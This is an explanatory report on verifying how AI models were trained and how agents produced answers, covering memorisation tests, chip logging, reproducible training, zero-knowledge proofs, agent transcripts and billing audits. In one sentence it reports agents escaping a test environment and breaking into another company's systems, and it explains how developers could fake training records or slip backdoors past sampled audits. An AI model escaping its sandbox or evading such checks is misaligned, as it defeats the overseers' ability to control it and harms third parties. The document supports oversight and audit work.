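A developer that hides some of its training data is harder to catch than a model thief because it has the real checkpoints and may be willing to use more computation to fake a record than it used for training. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) try to detect such a developer. The verifier receives a *training transcript*, which contains the data, code, settings and checkpoints.

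Their first tool stops the developer from choosing the starting weights or the order of the data. It hashes every training example, then hashes all the results together with a short random number to get a seed that determines both. In the one-weight example, replacing B with A in the record would change the seed, so the saved weights would no longer match the record. The tool also prevents a developer from designing an example to push the weights in a chosen direction, because the developer can't know what the weights will be when training reaches that example.

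The second tool relies on memorisation. A language model predicts a text slightly better just after training on it. For a text d and a checkpoint W,

memorisation(d, W) = average loss on held-out texts − loss on d,

where the held-out texts are ones the developer did not train on. Suppose the average loss on these is 3.30, and the loss on d falls from 3.31 before the segment that contains it to 3.24 after. Memorisation then rises from −0.01 to 0.06. A single text proves little, but the average over many texts should jump at the checkpoint right after their segment and then slowly decline. An invented checkpoint lacks this jump.

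Choi and colleagues found the pattern in GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and in Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. They trained the GPT-2 model themselves, on 8.8 billion tokens in 18 segments. The pattern was clearer in larger models but weaker towards the end of training, when the learning rate is low. They tested only 1% of the texts in each segment, and estimate that these checks add 1.3% to the computation used for training, excluding any reruns.

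The verifier can use the same measurements to check whether the developer skipped some of the data. The verifier first finds the increase in memorisation that 10% of held-out texts fail to reach. Skipped texts behave like held-out ones, so about 10% of them should also fail to reach it. If 4% of all the claimed texts fail, the developer can have skipped at most 40% of the claimed texts. In the GPT-2 tests, this bound reliably separated honest segments from those with even 5% of the data missing. It is only an upper limit, so the verifier still has to rerun a suspicious segment to confirm that data was skipped.

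| False transcript | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| Two training runs joined together | A jump in the weights, and no memory of the data before the join |
| Invented checkpoints between two real ones | No extra memorisation of the claimed data |
| Some claimed data skipped | Too many claimed texts that the model did not memorise |
| Undisclosed data in many segments | A rerun of a few random segments |
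| A lot of undisclosed data in a few segments | Unusually large changes in the weights, then a rerun |
| A little undisclosed data in a few segments | Only a rerun that happens to include one of those segments |

Memorisation can't expose undisclosed data because the verifier doesn't know which texts to test. If a developer added a little undisclosed data to one of 18 training segments and the verifier reran three at random, she would repeat a sixth of the training for a one in six chance of catching it. The developer could also skip some of the claimed data to make room for the undisclosed data, so that the weights change by a normal amount. Choi and colleagues therefore say that their method can't yet detect copyright violations or backdoors, which may need only a few examples. The method can also miss small direct edits to the weights.

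The seed rule fails for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, because the data doesn't exist when training starts. Developers of current reasoning models use a lot of reinforcement learning, so the rule doesn't cover an important part of their training. The verifier must also see the data, weights and code, and have hardware that can rerun a segment.

### Snapshots taken by the chips

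The methods described so far rely on checkpoints that the developer chooses to hand over, so a developer could keep an entire training run secret. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a system that governments could use to enforce rules on large training runs. The firmware on AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in memory. Developers would keep enough information about each run to explain the snapshots to an inspector, and governments would track the supply of chips so that nobody could assemble a large number of unmonitored ones.

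A large model is spread over many chips, so each chip's snapshot covers only part of it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests a chip could store a short hash of its part or send the full weights elsewhere, ideally with a signature. If the chip stores only a hash, the inspector compares it with the hash of the checkpoint the developer has kept. The developer then cannot invent the whole training history afterwards, because it has to match the weights the chips recorded.

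The snapshots don't identify the training data, so an inspector would still need to rerun segments of the training run or test for memorisation, perhaps in a data centre that both sides trust. The same 2025 report rates the feasibility of logging on chips as slightly below medium and gives a time frame of one to five years. The developer also physically controls the chips, so the firmware and signing keys would have to withstand the kinds of attacks that have broken server TEEs.

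### Reproducing a training run exactly

Another way to deal with false histories is to allow no difference between the original weights and those from repeated training. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) considers a client who pays a company to train a model and later suspects the company of adding data or cutting the training short. An auditor repeats the training on another type of GPU and should get identical weights.

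Both sides calculate with more digits than the model needs and round after each operation, which removes most of the differences between GPUs. It fails when a result lies almost exactly halfway between two rounded values. Suppose they round to two decimal places:

- The trainer gets 0.12502 and rounds up to 0.13.
- The auditor gets 0.12498 and rounds down to 0.12.

The trainer therefore records that it rounded up, and the auditor also rounds up. Copying every decision can cause errors, however. If the trainer gets 0.12001 and the auditor gets 0.11999, both round to 0.12 independently, but copying the trainer's "down" would give the auditor 0.11. So the trainer records its decision only when the result is far enough from the rounded value, which also shortens the log.

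Both sides then build a Merkle tree from their checkpoints. If the roots match, the training was correct. If not, they find the first checkpoint at which they disagree and have a judge rerun that interval, much as two providers do in Verde. For a thousand checkpoints, the search takes about ten comparisons. The rounding log lets each side keep its own GPU's usual order of additions, which Verde does not allow.

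Srivastava and colleagues trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, and GPT-2, with 117 million, on three types of NVIDIA GPU. Each model ended with identical weights on all three. They calculate that proof-of-learning would need over 140 times as much storage if it compared the weights at every step, and would still make some errors.

The time required is harder to reduce. A full audit takes at least as much computation as the original training, and Choi and colleagues point out that a government auditing everyone this way would need as much computing power as all the developers combined. Training is also slower because the trainer calculates with 64-bit numbers to produce a model with 32-bit weights. A frontier developer would lose much of the speed that AI chips get from 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. In return, the client needs an auditor only if she becomes suspicious.

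When reruns reproduce results exactly, several verifiers can share the work by checking random parts. In *SEDULity* (2025), a design for blockchains, the trainer divides training into stages and a group of verifiers each rerun a few. The hash of each result must match the trainer's. Five verifiers who each rerun four random stages have about an 88% chance of catching a trainer that falsified 10% of the stages, but only 18% if it falsified 1%. One stage could be enough to add a backdoor, so a client worried about backdoors would need the full audit.

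Newer methods aim to make the evidence easier to check. *OVIG* (2026) uses signals from the gradients for optimistic verification. In *Training Witnesses* (2026), the trainer produces a "tape" that a verifier can read in one pass, using memory that does not grow with the number of training steps. Checking the tape should take substantially less computation than repeating the run, though the amount still grows in proportion to the run's length. The tape can also include the model's highest token scores for each training input, which makes it harder to hide a false update without changing how well the model performs. The paper supports these properties with experiments, not proofs.

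## Can a frontier training run be proved without revealing it?

No published work proves the whole of a large language model's *pre-training*, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. The largest training proofs that Xia and colleagues list cover single fine-tuning steps for models with up to 13 billion parameters, and each takes about 1,000 times as long as the step it proves. A frontier run can have millions of steps. A proposal from June 2026 would have the developer record the whole run and prove only random parts of it, but the argument that this would keep the overhead manageable rests mostly on estimates.

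### What one training step adds to a proof

Checkpoint replay needs a tolerance for rounding and an auditor who can see the weights and the data. A zero-knowledge proof of training would need neither, and would show that the agreed procedure, run from committed starting weights on committed data, produced the weights behind *c*.

Take a network with two weights, w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 1, and a ReLU between them. The input is 2, the correct answer is 4, the loss is half the squared error and the learning rate is 0.01. One training step has three parts:

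1. **Forward pass.** The first weight gives z = 3 × 2 = 6, ReLU leaves this as a = 6, and the output is 1 × 6 = 6. The error is 6 − 4 = 2.
2. **Backward pass.** The gradient for w₂ is 2 × a = 12. For w₁, the computer passes the error back through w₂, which gives 2 × 1 = 2, and then through ReLU, which lets it through because z is positive. Multiplying by the input gives a gradient of 4.
3. **Update.** The new weights are w₁ = 3 − 0.04 = 2.96 and w₂ = 1 − 0.12 = 0.88.

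A proof of inference covers only the forward pass, but a proof of training must also cover the backward pass and the weight updates. Each matrix product in the forward pass leads to two more in the backward pass, one for the gradient of the weights and one for the gradient passed back to the previous layer. Sumcheck can handle all three, but the amount of matrix arithmetic to prove roughly triples. The update adds more work for every weight. Adam, a widely used update rule, keeps two running averages per weight and divides one by the square root of the other. The prover also has to commit to new weights after every step, rather than just once as in inference.

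The proofs must then form a chain. The commitment to the weights at the end of one step must match the commitment at the start of the next, and each step's examples must come from the committed data in the agreed order. If even one step is missing from the chain, the developer could have done anything in that step.

### From small networks to adapters

ReLU appears twice in a training step, because the backward pass has to block the gradient wherever the forward pass set a negative number to zero. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *zkDL*, have the prover split each z into its absolute value |z| and a bit s, which is 1 if z is positive and 0 if it is negative. Three equations then cover both directions:

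z = |z| × (2s − 1)

a = |z| × s

gradient at z = gradient at a × s

For z = −6, s is 0, so a is 0 and the gradient stops there. The verifier combines the three equations using a random number and checks them together.

Since the prover commits to all these values, it can stack the same operation from every layer and from many training steps and prove them together, instead of proving the layers in order. A proof of N stacked matrix products is larger than a proof of one by only an amount proportional to log N. Sun and colleagues took less than a second to prove a training step on 64 images for an 8-layer network with 10 million parameters. At that speed, one pass over the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 would take at most 13 minutes to prove.

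*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, a 2024 system, takes about 15 minutes to prove each training step of VGG-11, a standard image classifier. The two systems proved different networks, so these times don't show which method is faster.

For language models, researchers have so far proved the training of *adapters*. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the developer freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to W. If W is 4,096 × 4,096 and the thin matrices have a width of 8, the developer trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The prover can commit to W once and skip the gradient for W, but still has to prove the forward pass through the whole model and carry the gradient back through the frozen layers.

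VeriLoRA proves fine-tuning steps for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step takes 122 to 249 seconds on an 80 GB A100, after 156 to 554 seconds for the commitments. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the prover allocates a total of about 2.9 TB of GPU memory over one step, and it fits on the GPU only because it works on one layer at a time. At that rate, proving a short fine-tuning job of 1,000 steps would take 34 to 69 hours on one GPU.

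The method in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) also links the steps. It folds their proofs into one certificate of about 4 to 6 MB, which takes less than 200 milliseconds to check. The certificate ties each batch to a committed list of data sources and licences, and can enforce a quota for each source. The prover does not check the list, so a wrong licence would not invalidate the certificate. Akgül and colleagues claim 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step, but Xia and colleagues note that the paper does not report the size of the model, so the result cannot be compared with VeriLoRA.

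### Proving the result instead of the steps

Liang and colleagues avoid the cost of the steps by proving a different claim. Their system, zkLLMPoT, dates from October 2026 and works as follows:

1. The auditor chooses a measure, such as the loss on some texts, and a range of acceptable values.
2. The developer commits to the finished weights.
3. The auditor picks the texts, which the developer could not have known when it made the commitment.
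4. The developer runs an integer version of the model on these texts and proves the resulting value.
5. The auditor checks the proof and whether the value is in the range.

Only the forward pass needs proving, so the computation required does not depend on how long the training took. For texts of 512 tokens, Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The auditor needs less than half a second to check the proof. These times come from benchmarks of the model's main operations, not from complete proofs.

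Although the name stands for "proof of training", the method shows how well the finished weights perform, not where they came from. A thief who copied the weights would pass, as would a developer who secretly trained on medical records or used ten times the declared compute. Garg and colleagues set a stricter standard in 2023, requiring the prover to show that a declared algorithm produced the committed model from committed data. Liang and colleagues note that early systems of that kind handle only demonstration models such as logistic regression.

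zkLLMPoT is closer to the benchmark proofs of South and colleagues, with the advantage that the developer cannot train on the test. A regulator could use it to confirm a claimed score, to compare a model's accuracy for two groups of people, or to check that a fine-tuned model improves on an earlier committed version. An auditor can also ask for the loss on one particular text, to test whether the model memorised it. This could help an author who suspects that a developer used her book. A high loss would not clear the developer, since models memorise only some of their training data.

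### The cost of proving every step

Governments have a reason to want the stricter kind of proof. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk if its training compute exceeds about 10²⁵ operations, and developers report their own figures. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang aim to make such claims checkable in their June 2026 preprint, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. They cite a 2025 estimate by Mauricio Baker and colleagues that proving a training run would have an overhead of about 500,000 times.

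Consider a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about 13 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Suppose that 100,000 GPUs each carry out 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. Training then takes

5 × 10²⁶ / (10⁵ × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds,

or 145 days. At 500,000 times the computation, the same GPUs would need almost 200,000 years to produce the proof. Proving a sample would not help much either. If the run had a million steps, proving just one of them would take half as much computation as the entire training run.

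The estimate may be too pessimistic. At VeriLoRA's factor of about 1,000, the proof would take around 400 years. A training prover with FlashProve's overhead of 70 to 95 times would need 28 to 38 years for the full run, but it could prove one step in 1,000 with less than a tenth of the compute used for training. Nobody has built such a prover, though, and extending FlashProve to the backward pass and the weight update could raise its overhead considerably.

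Both systems also prove integer arithmetic, which is a bigger problem in training than in inference. A provider can round finished weights and serve the integer model. In training, every rounding difference changes the weights the next step starts from, so the developer would have to train in integers from the beginning. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, no frontier developer currently does all of its pre-training in 8-bit integers.

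### Recording the run and proving samples

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would let the developer keep its floating-point arithmetic and prove only what an auditor asks for:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a commitment to a private specification of the procedure, the data and the starting weights.
2. The auditor picks random examples from the data, and the developer proves one training step on them. This shows that its GPUs can actually run the specified procedure.
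3. During training, the GPUs hash six intermediate results per layer at every step. The hashes go into a public chain, so the developer cannot change them later.
4. A device on the connections between servers hashes the messages that pass through.
5. After the run, the auditor signs the end of the chain and reveals a random seed to which she committed beforehand. The seed determines which steps, layers and numbers the developer has to prove.
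6. The developer loads the stored weights for those steps, repeats the calculations, and proves that the chosen numbers fit the hashes from the GPUs and the network.

Without the network device, a developer could publish hashes of an invented run whose numbers are all consistent. Servers exchange activations and gradients during training, so a record of this traffic ties the hashes to real activity and lets the auditor count the training steps. In the stronger version of the design, the auditor owns the device. The weaker version relies on network cards with attested firmware, so the auditor has to trust their manufacturer. Neither version records traffic between GPUs in the same server.

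The developer would generate the proofs with a *zero-knowledge virtual machine*, which proves that a general program ran correctly, and add circuits that reproduce how a GPU rounds. One multiplication and addition takes about 90 equations. The specification stays private, and the auditor learns little more than the number of layers and the model's approximate size. FlashProve, by contrast, reveals the architecture.

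Freivalds' test fails in floating-point arithmetic, because A(Br) and Cr add their terms in different orders and round differently. The developer instead proves 4,605 random entries of each matrix product. If 1% of the entries are false, the chance that the sample includes none of them is

0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵ ≈ 10⁻²⁰.

A single false entry is much harder to find. In a 2,048 × 16,384 matrix, which has 33.5 million entries, the sample would miss it more than 99.9% of the time.

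### Where the 2–10% comes from

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that all this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model like Llama 3.1 405B, and that a working proof of concept could be ready in about 36 months. They expect purpose-built verification chips to take six to ten years. Only part of the cost estimate comes from measurements:

| Item | Share of training cost | Basis |
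|---|---|---|
| Making the calculations exactly repeatable | 1.6–8.2% | Tests with a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s |
| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5–1.5% | A target for better software, since a prototype added 1.6–3.3% |
| Storing the weights of the last 100 steps | Under 0.1% | An estimate, based on 81 TB of data |
| Proving the sampled parts | About 0.33% | An estimate, based on an assumed prover speed |

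The overhead of repeatable calculations rose from 1.6% with training texts of 2,048 tokens to 8.2% with texts of 8,192, so longer texts could push it above the stated range. The tests also left out *tensor parallelism*, a method commonly used by developers of large models in which several GPUs share each matrix product. The repeatable settings for its communication reduced bandwidth by 64% or 89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect this to have little effect because GPUs can calculate while they communicate, but they have not tested it in a full training run.

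The storage estimate covers only a moving window of 100 steps. To answer questions about any of 100,000 steps, the developer would have to keep 81,000 TB of weights or save enough information to repeat the run exactly from its checkpoints.

In a $100 million run of 100,000 steps, the 0.33% for proofs is $326,000. That pays for 10,000 checks of single operations, 500 of half a layer (its forward or backward pass), 100 of six consecutive layers and 10 of a full step. If 1% of the steps were false, 10 full-step proofs would have about a 10% chance of including one. With 1,000 full-step proofs, the chance of missing every false step would fall to 0.004%, but the proofs would cost about $14 million. A single false step, such as one that plants a backdoor, would still have a 99% chance of escaping this larger sample.

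The cost estimate assumes that even a "full step" has only 2,048 tokens. Llama 3.1 405B's training took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens by the usual rule of six operations per weight and token. Spread over 100,000 steps, that is 156 million tokens per step. The auditor would therefore have to sample within each step as well, or the proofs would cost far more.

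The proposal looks much better for checking compute alone. To hide a bigger run, a developer has to use a bigger model, more steps or more data:

- A bigger model does not match the commitment to the starting weights, or produces more traffic than the specification allows.
- Extra steps produce extra messages on the network.
- If the developer trains on twice the declared data, half the steps use examples from outside the committed set. Seven random checks would all miss this with a probability of 1 in 2⁷, or less than 1%.

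Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that such an audit costs $15,000 to $25,000, on top of the cost of recording the run. A few proofs could therefore be enough for a regulator that only wants to enforce a compute threshold.

### What the design does not yet cover

The design covers only the pre-training of *dense* models, which use all their weights for every token. It does not cover mixtures of experts or reinforcement learning, which most frontier developers rely on. In both, the calculation depends on the model's own outputs during training, which the developer cannot specify beforehand. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list these two extensions and training spread over several data centres among thirteen open problems.

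They consider the backward pass the greatest risk. Nobody has proved it for a complete language model in the floating-point arithmetic that GPUs use, and their first target is a transformer with just one million parameters. If the backward pass can't be proved, they would have to redesign the protocol.

Matching the network record to the hashes is also unsolved, because communication software splits and combines numbers in ways that depend on its settings. In a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also expect 100 to 1,000 silent hardware errors, in which a chip produces a wrong number without reporting a fault. Such an error could make an honest developer fail a check, or give a dishonest developer an excuse for a deliberate change. The 36-month timeline assumes coordinated progress on all these problems, so it is better read as a target than as a forecast.

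### Checking training between rival states

An agreement between rival states would need evidence that is reliable even when a government helps its companies cheat. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft by Cankaya, outlines a design for this case. The draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI.

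The draft also combines network observation, hashes and random challenges, but it replaces the proofs with re-execution. Devices on the network hash everything that enters or leaves a group of servers, and only the hashes go to the other state. When that state picks some hashes to check, the operator feeds the underlying data into a sealed room in its own data centre. The room contains at least three separate computer systems, one trusted by each side and one by a third party. Each system repeats the calculation, and a short verdict leaves the room only if they all agree.

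Cankaya keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a tentative second option in case they come to require little enough computation. They would have the advantage of keeping the operator's secrets out of any machine built by a rival. The sealed room does put those secrets in such a machine, and a leak of even a few bits could matter, so both sides would have to guard the room and inspect its cables. The design does not rely on attestation, because neither state could be sure that the other had not tampered with the chips.

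Re-execution takes much less computation than proving. Repeating one step in 1,000 on three systems would add about 0.3% to the computation if those systems were as efficient as the original machines, although imitating a GPU's rounding on other chips would take longer. Re-execution could also cover mixtures of experts and reinforcement learning if the operator records enough to repeat them exactly. Cankaya wants a system that states could install in weeks or months, for less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1%.

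Training is harder to observe this way than inference. A few hundred chips can serve a model by themselves and exchange little more than text with the outside, so a device at the boundary has little traffic to record. In a large training run, the chips constantly exchange gradients, so either the monitored group must include the whole cluster, or the devices must handle the much faster connections inside it, probably by recording only random samples of the traffic.

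Nobody has yet built either system in full. Both would cover only the data centres that the auditor knows about. To detect a training run on undeclared machines, governments would still need something like the AI chip tracking that Shavit proposed.

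## What must be covered when the answer comes from an agent?

An *agent* is a program that calls a language model repeatedly and uses the model's output to choose each next step, such as searching a website or running code. The program adds each result to the model's next input and continues until the model stops calling tools. A proof of a single model run therefore covers only part of how an agent's answer was produced. If a search tool returns false information, the answer can be wrong even though every run of the model has a valid proof.

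### One coding task, part by part

Suppose a customer asks a software firm to fix a billing program that rounds sales tax incorrectly. The firm uses a coding agent and puts its own hidden instructions before her request. The agent reads her files, has a cheaper model summarise the longest one, and looks up the tax rule on a government website. Its first two patches fail the tests and the third passes. An engineer at the firm then changes a line and sends her the result.

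| Part of the task | Evidence that could cover it | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | A commitment to the complete input | Their content, unless the firm opens the commitment |
| The customer's files | Hashes that she compares with her own copies | Whether the agent read the right ones |
| Two models | A separate value *c* for each, with a proof or signed reply for every call | Whether the cheaper model was good enough |
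| The tax rule | An authenticated record of the web connection | Whether the page is correct |
| Test results | A second run of the tests, or a proof that the test program ran | Whether the tests look for the right faults |
| The program that runs the agent | Attestation of its software | Faults in that software |
| The two failed patches | A list of attempts, committed to in advance | Attempts made before the list began |
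| The engineer's edit | Her signature on the versions before and after | Whether she wrote the change herself |

The verifier also has to check how the parts fit together. In call k, the model receives the input xₖ and returns yₖ, and a tool returns the result oₖ. In the simplest kind of agent, the next input is

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ ‖ yₖ ‖ oₖ.

If the customer checks each call separately, the firm can add a sentence to x₄, perhaps a false claim that the tax rule changed last month. The proof that the model turned x₄ into y₄ would still be valid. She would notice the added sentence only by checking that x₄ consists only of x₃, y₃ and o₃.

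*VET Your Agent* (2025) proposes an *Agent Identity Document*, which specifies an agent's configuration and the kinds of proof needed to verify it. The framework can combine hardware attestation, cryptographic proofs and authenticated web connections. If the firm publishes the document before the work starts, it can't switch to weaker evidence later.

### Proving a whole transcript at once

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *zkAgent*, consider a provider that runs both the model and some of its tools. This provider could substitute a cheaper model or invent a tool result to steer the agent's next step. Their system proves the model's entire calculation, from looking up the numbers that represent each input token to choosing the output tokens. It also attaches a proof to each tool result and combines all the proofs into one.

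A single pass is enough for the whole transcript, as it is for one finished answer. This works because the *causal mask* lets each token draw only on the tokens before it, so text added later doesn't change the activations of earlier text.

For example, a short transcript might contain:

- 200 tokens of instructions and request
- 20 tokens in which the model asks for a file
- 150 tokens from the file
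- 80 tokens in which the model writes a patch

The model generated 100 of these 450 tokens, and the proof has to show that it did. The other 350 came from outside the model, so the verifier needs other evidence of their source.

The method suits a transcript that only grows and involves one model. Many agents shorten their history when it gets too long, or give part of the work to another model, as the agent in the billing example did. Each time this happens, the method needs a separate pass and a link to the rest of the transcript.

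For a 512-token GPT-2 transcript, proving took 0.40 seconds per token, or about 3.4 minutes in all, and checking took 0.42 seconds. Wang, Lou and colleagues report that their prover is 767 times as fast as zkGPT, the GPT-2 prover from 2025. Most of this speedup comes from not making a separate proof for each token, which can make proving up to 512 times as fast for a transcript of this length.

They also proved a real coding assistant's run in 99.74 seconds and checked the proof in 0.28 seconds. If the model was the size of GPT-2 and the speed was the same, 99.74 seconds would cover only about 250 tokens. At that speed, a transcript of 100,000 tokens, which is not unusual for a coding agent, would take at least 11 hours to prove. FlashProve is much faster, even with a far larger model, but it does not cover tools.

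### Proving where a web page came from

Websites protect their traffic with TLS, the encryption behind addresses that start with "https". The server proves its identity with a certificate, and the two sides agree on secret keys for the session. This lets the agent verify that it is connected to the real government website. But a saved copy of the session would not prove to the customer that the page is genuine, because the agent's operator also has the keys and could have forged it.

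*TLSNotary* is a protocol that solves this by splitting the keys. In outline:

1. The agent connects to the website with the help of a second party, the *notary*. Each holds only a share of the session keys, so neither can forge a message from the server.
2. The notary helps with the encryption without seeing the page's text.
3. The agent commits to what it received, and the notary signs the commitment.
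4. The agent later reveals the parts that matter and proves that they match the commitment. It can keep passwords and other private data hidden.

The website does not have to change anything. In a related approach, a proxy forwards and records the encrypted traffic, and the agent later gives a zero-knowledge proof of what the traffic contained. People often call such methods *zkTLS*, and zkAgent can use them for its tool results. For a tool that runs a program, such as the tests in the billing example, zkAgent can use a zero-knowledge virtual machine. The customer has the code, though, so she could rerun the tests instead.

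A dishonest notary can help the agent's operator forge a page, so the firm should not supply the notary. The customer could act as the notary herself if she is online during the task. She also has to check the website's address, because the firm could put a false tax rule on its own website and get a genuine record of it. Even a record from the right website shows only what the server sent, which could be out of date or contain text that someone planted to mislead agents.

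The same technique helps against the relays described earlier. A relay that notarised its connection to Anthropic could show that a reply came from Anthropic's server. The customer would still have to trust Anthropic about which weights produced it.

### What TRACE records

On 25 August 2026, OPAQUE (2026), a company that sells confidential computing, announced TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation, and Compliance Evidence), a common format for records of what an agent did. A TRACE record lists the software that ran, the policies that governed it, the sensitivity of its data and the tools it used. The format builds on existing standards for attestation, identifying running programs and tracing how software was made.

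In the billing example, a record could show that the firm ran an approved version of its agent, that a rule against sending customer files elsewhere was in force, and that the agent used the web-search and testing tools. It could show that the tax page was genuine only if the search tool supplied its own evidence. If someone had labelled a confidential file as public, the record would include the wrong label.

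A TRACE record can only include actions that pass through the software that writes it, so OPAQUE's chief executive goes too far in claiming that TRACE can prove what agents "actually did". The company cites the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents found a way out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. A TRACE record might have shown that the test environment's rules were loaded, but it would not have included anything the agents did outside the monitored software. TRACE also relies on TEEs, which an operator with physical access may be able to break.

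AMD, Intel and Microsoft are founding collaborators, and the Linux Foundation will govern the standard. OPAQUE reports more than 135,000 downloads of its reference library in ten weeks, but automated systems also download such packages, so the figure doesn't measure how many companies use the library.

### Reasoning tokens on the bill

Many providers charge for reasoning tokens that the customer cannot read. At $20 per million output tokens, a reply with 500 visible tokens and 9,500 hidden ones costs 20 cents, of which one cent is for the visible text. If the provider overstated the hidden count as 19,500, the customer would pay 40 cents for the same reply. The unexplained input tokens that some relays reported raise the same problem.

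A provider could put the hidden tokens into a Merkle tree and give the customer the root with the bill. An auditor could then open random positions to confirm that a token exists at each one. But the provider could fill the tree with meaningless tokens, so the auditor would also need to test whether the model generated them. Token-DiFR could test this if the auditor had the weights, the random seed and the complete trace.

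Providers keep reasoning traces secret partly so that competitors cannot train on them, and may not want to show them to an auditor. A server running in a TEE could count the tokens and sign the total along with the answer. A zero-knowledge proof could establish the trace's length without revealing its content or relying on the hardware. It would have to show that the model generated every token, including the one that ended the reasoning.

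Even if the token count is accurate, a provider could pad the bill by lowering the score of the token that ends the reasoning, so that the model writes more. To prevent this, the procedure *P* has to specify the stopping rule. Even then, the developer could train the model to reason at greater length, and customers could notice this only by comparing bills and results across services.

### Attempts that nobody reports

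A proof that an agent solved a problem does not show how often it failed first. If attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds 5% of the time has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. Its developer could publish a valid proof of one successful attempt, and readers might think the agent was reliable.

The developer can rule this out by committing to its attempts in advance:

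1. It publishes a commitment to the weights, instructions, tools and stopping rule.
2. An outsider supplies a fresh random value.
3. The developer numbers its attempts from 1. A hash of the random value and the attempt's number determines all the random choices in that attempt.
4. It reports the result of every attempt, including those it abandoned.

If the developer then publishes a proof of attempt 37, everyone can see that 36 others came before it. But web pages and other tool results can change between runs, so the developer could repeat attempt 1 until it got a helpful search result. To rule this out, it would have to send an outsider a hash of each tool result as it arrived. The developer could also practise on the problem before step 1 and put what it learned into the instructions, so readers need to see the instructions too.

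Hashes and signatures can make ordinary logs harder to alter. AI Accelerator Institute's *verifiable execution for ai agents* describes logs in which each entry includes a hash of the previous one, so deleting an entry breaks the chain. But whoever keeps the log can delete an entry and recalculate all the later hashes, unless an outsider already has one of them. The same page describes a ledger by Zhou and colleagues in which two parties sign every exchange between an agent and a tool, which helps when different companies run the agent and the tool. Neither method reveals an attempt that the operator never logged.

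### The enzyme dispute

In September 2026, scientists disagreed about how much of a biological discovery an AI had made by itself. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The enzyme system, which Anthropic named ART, occurs mainly in viruses that infect bacteria. It consists of a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA), a partner gene and a long array of repeated DNA.

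*Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) reports that about 950 agents examined more than 200,000 known reverse transcriptases in 21 hours, using about 210 million tokens. They narrowed 3,500 candidates to 20, and one agent noticed the repeats. The enzyme was already known, so the claimed discovery was the arrangement around it, and nobody yet knows what the system does.

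Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, replied that he and his colleagues had studied the same systems for four years without publishing their results. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, reports that he had shared drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the enzymes with Claude. His group had also told Claude about its analysis of data from a 2022 experiment, and Anthropic's agents later used the same data. Anthropic denies training Claude on any user transcripts and says its molecular biology team cannot see them.

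Mestre does not claim to have proof that Anthropic used his work. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he says that information from his work may have reached the model through training, or that Anthropic's scientists may have known more and guided the search more than the announcement implied. He considers the second explanation more plausible.

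There is some evidence that knowledge of the systems had spread, though elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas* describes Mestre's private material as the only way the model could have learned of them. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, told the New York Times that many people in the field knew about the systems, and a company for which Mestre had consulted filed a patent in 2023 that covered some of the enzymes. None of this shows that Anthropic's team knew about them.

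Anthropic did not publish its exact prompts. If it had committed to a complete transcript as the search ran, and later opened it to an independent biologist, that person could have answered several questions:

- Did the prompt mention jumbo phages (the large viruses in which Mestre found the enzymes) or repeated DNA?
- Did the five example enzymes that the scientists supplied point towards the result?
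- Did any of Mestre's files enter the agents' input?
- Did an agent find the 2022 data by itself, and had it already noticed the repeats?
- Did anyone intervene during the 21 hours?

If the biologist had also had a list of attempts, they could have checked whether Anthropic had run earlier searches with other prompts. The transcript would not have to be public, and a signed record from a TEE might be enough. Proving all 210 million tokens would take one GPU at least 22 days at FlashProve's speed, if FlashProve could handle that length and the model were like Llama 4 Maverick.

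A clean transcript would be evidence that nobody steered the search while it ran, but the model could still have learned the content of Mestre's files in training, even if none of them appeared in the input. To test Anthropic's denial, an auditor would need evidence about the training data. A memorisation test on Mestre's drafts could provide some, but a negative result would not rule out that the model was trained on them.

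People can also influence a model through its training. Anthropic says one team works on everything from training Claude in biology to running laboratory experiments. If a biologist who knew about such arrays had helped design the training tasks, the model might look for them without any hint in the prompt. The transcript would not show that influence, or what the scientists knew when they chose the five examples.

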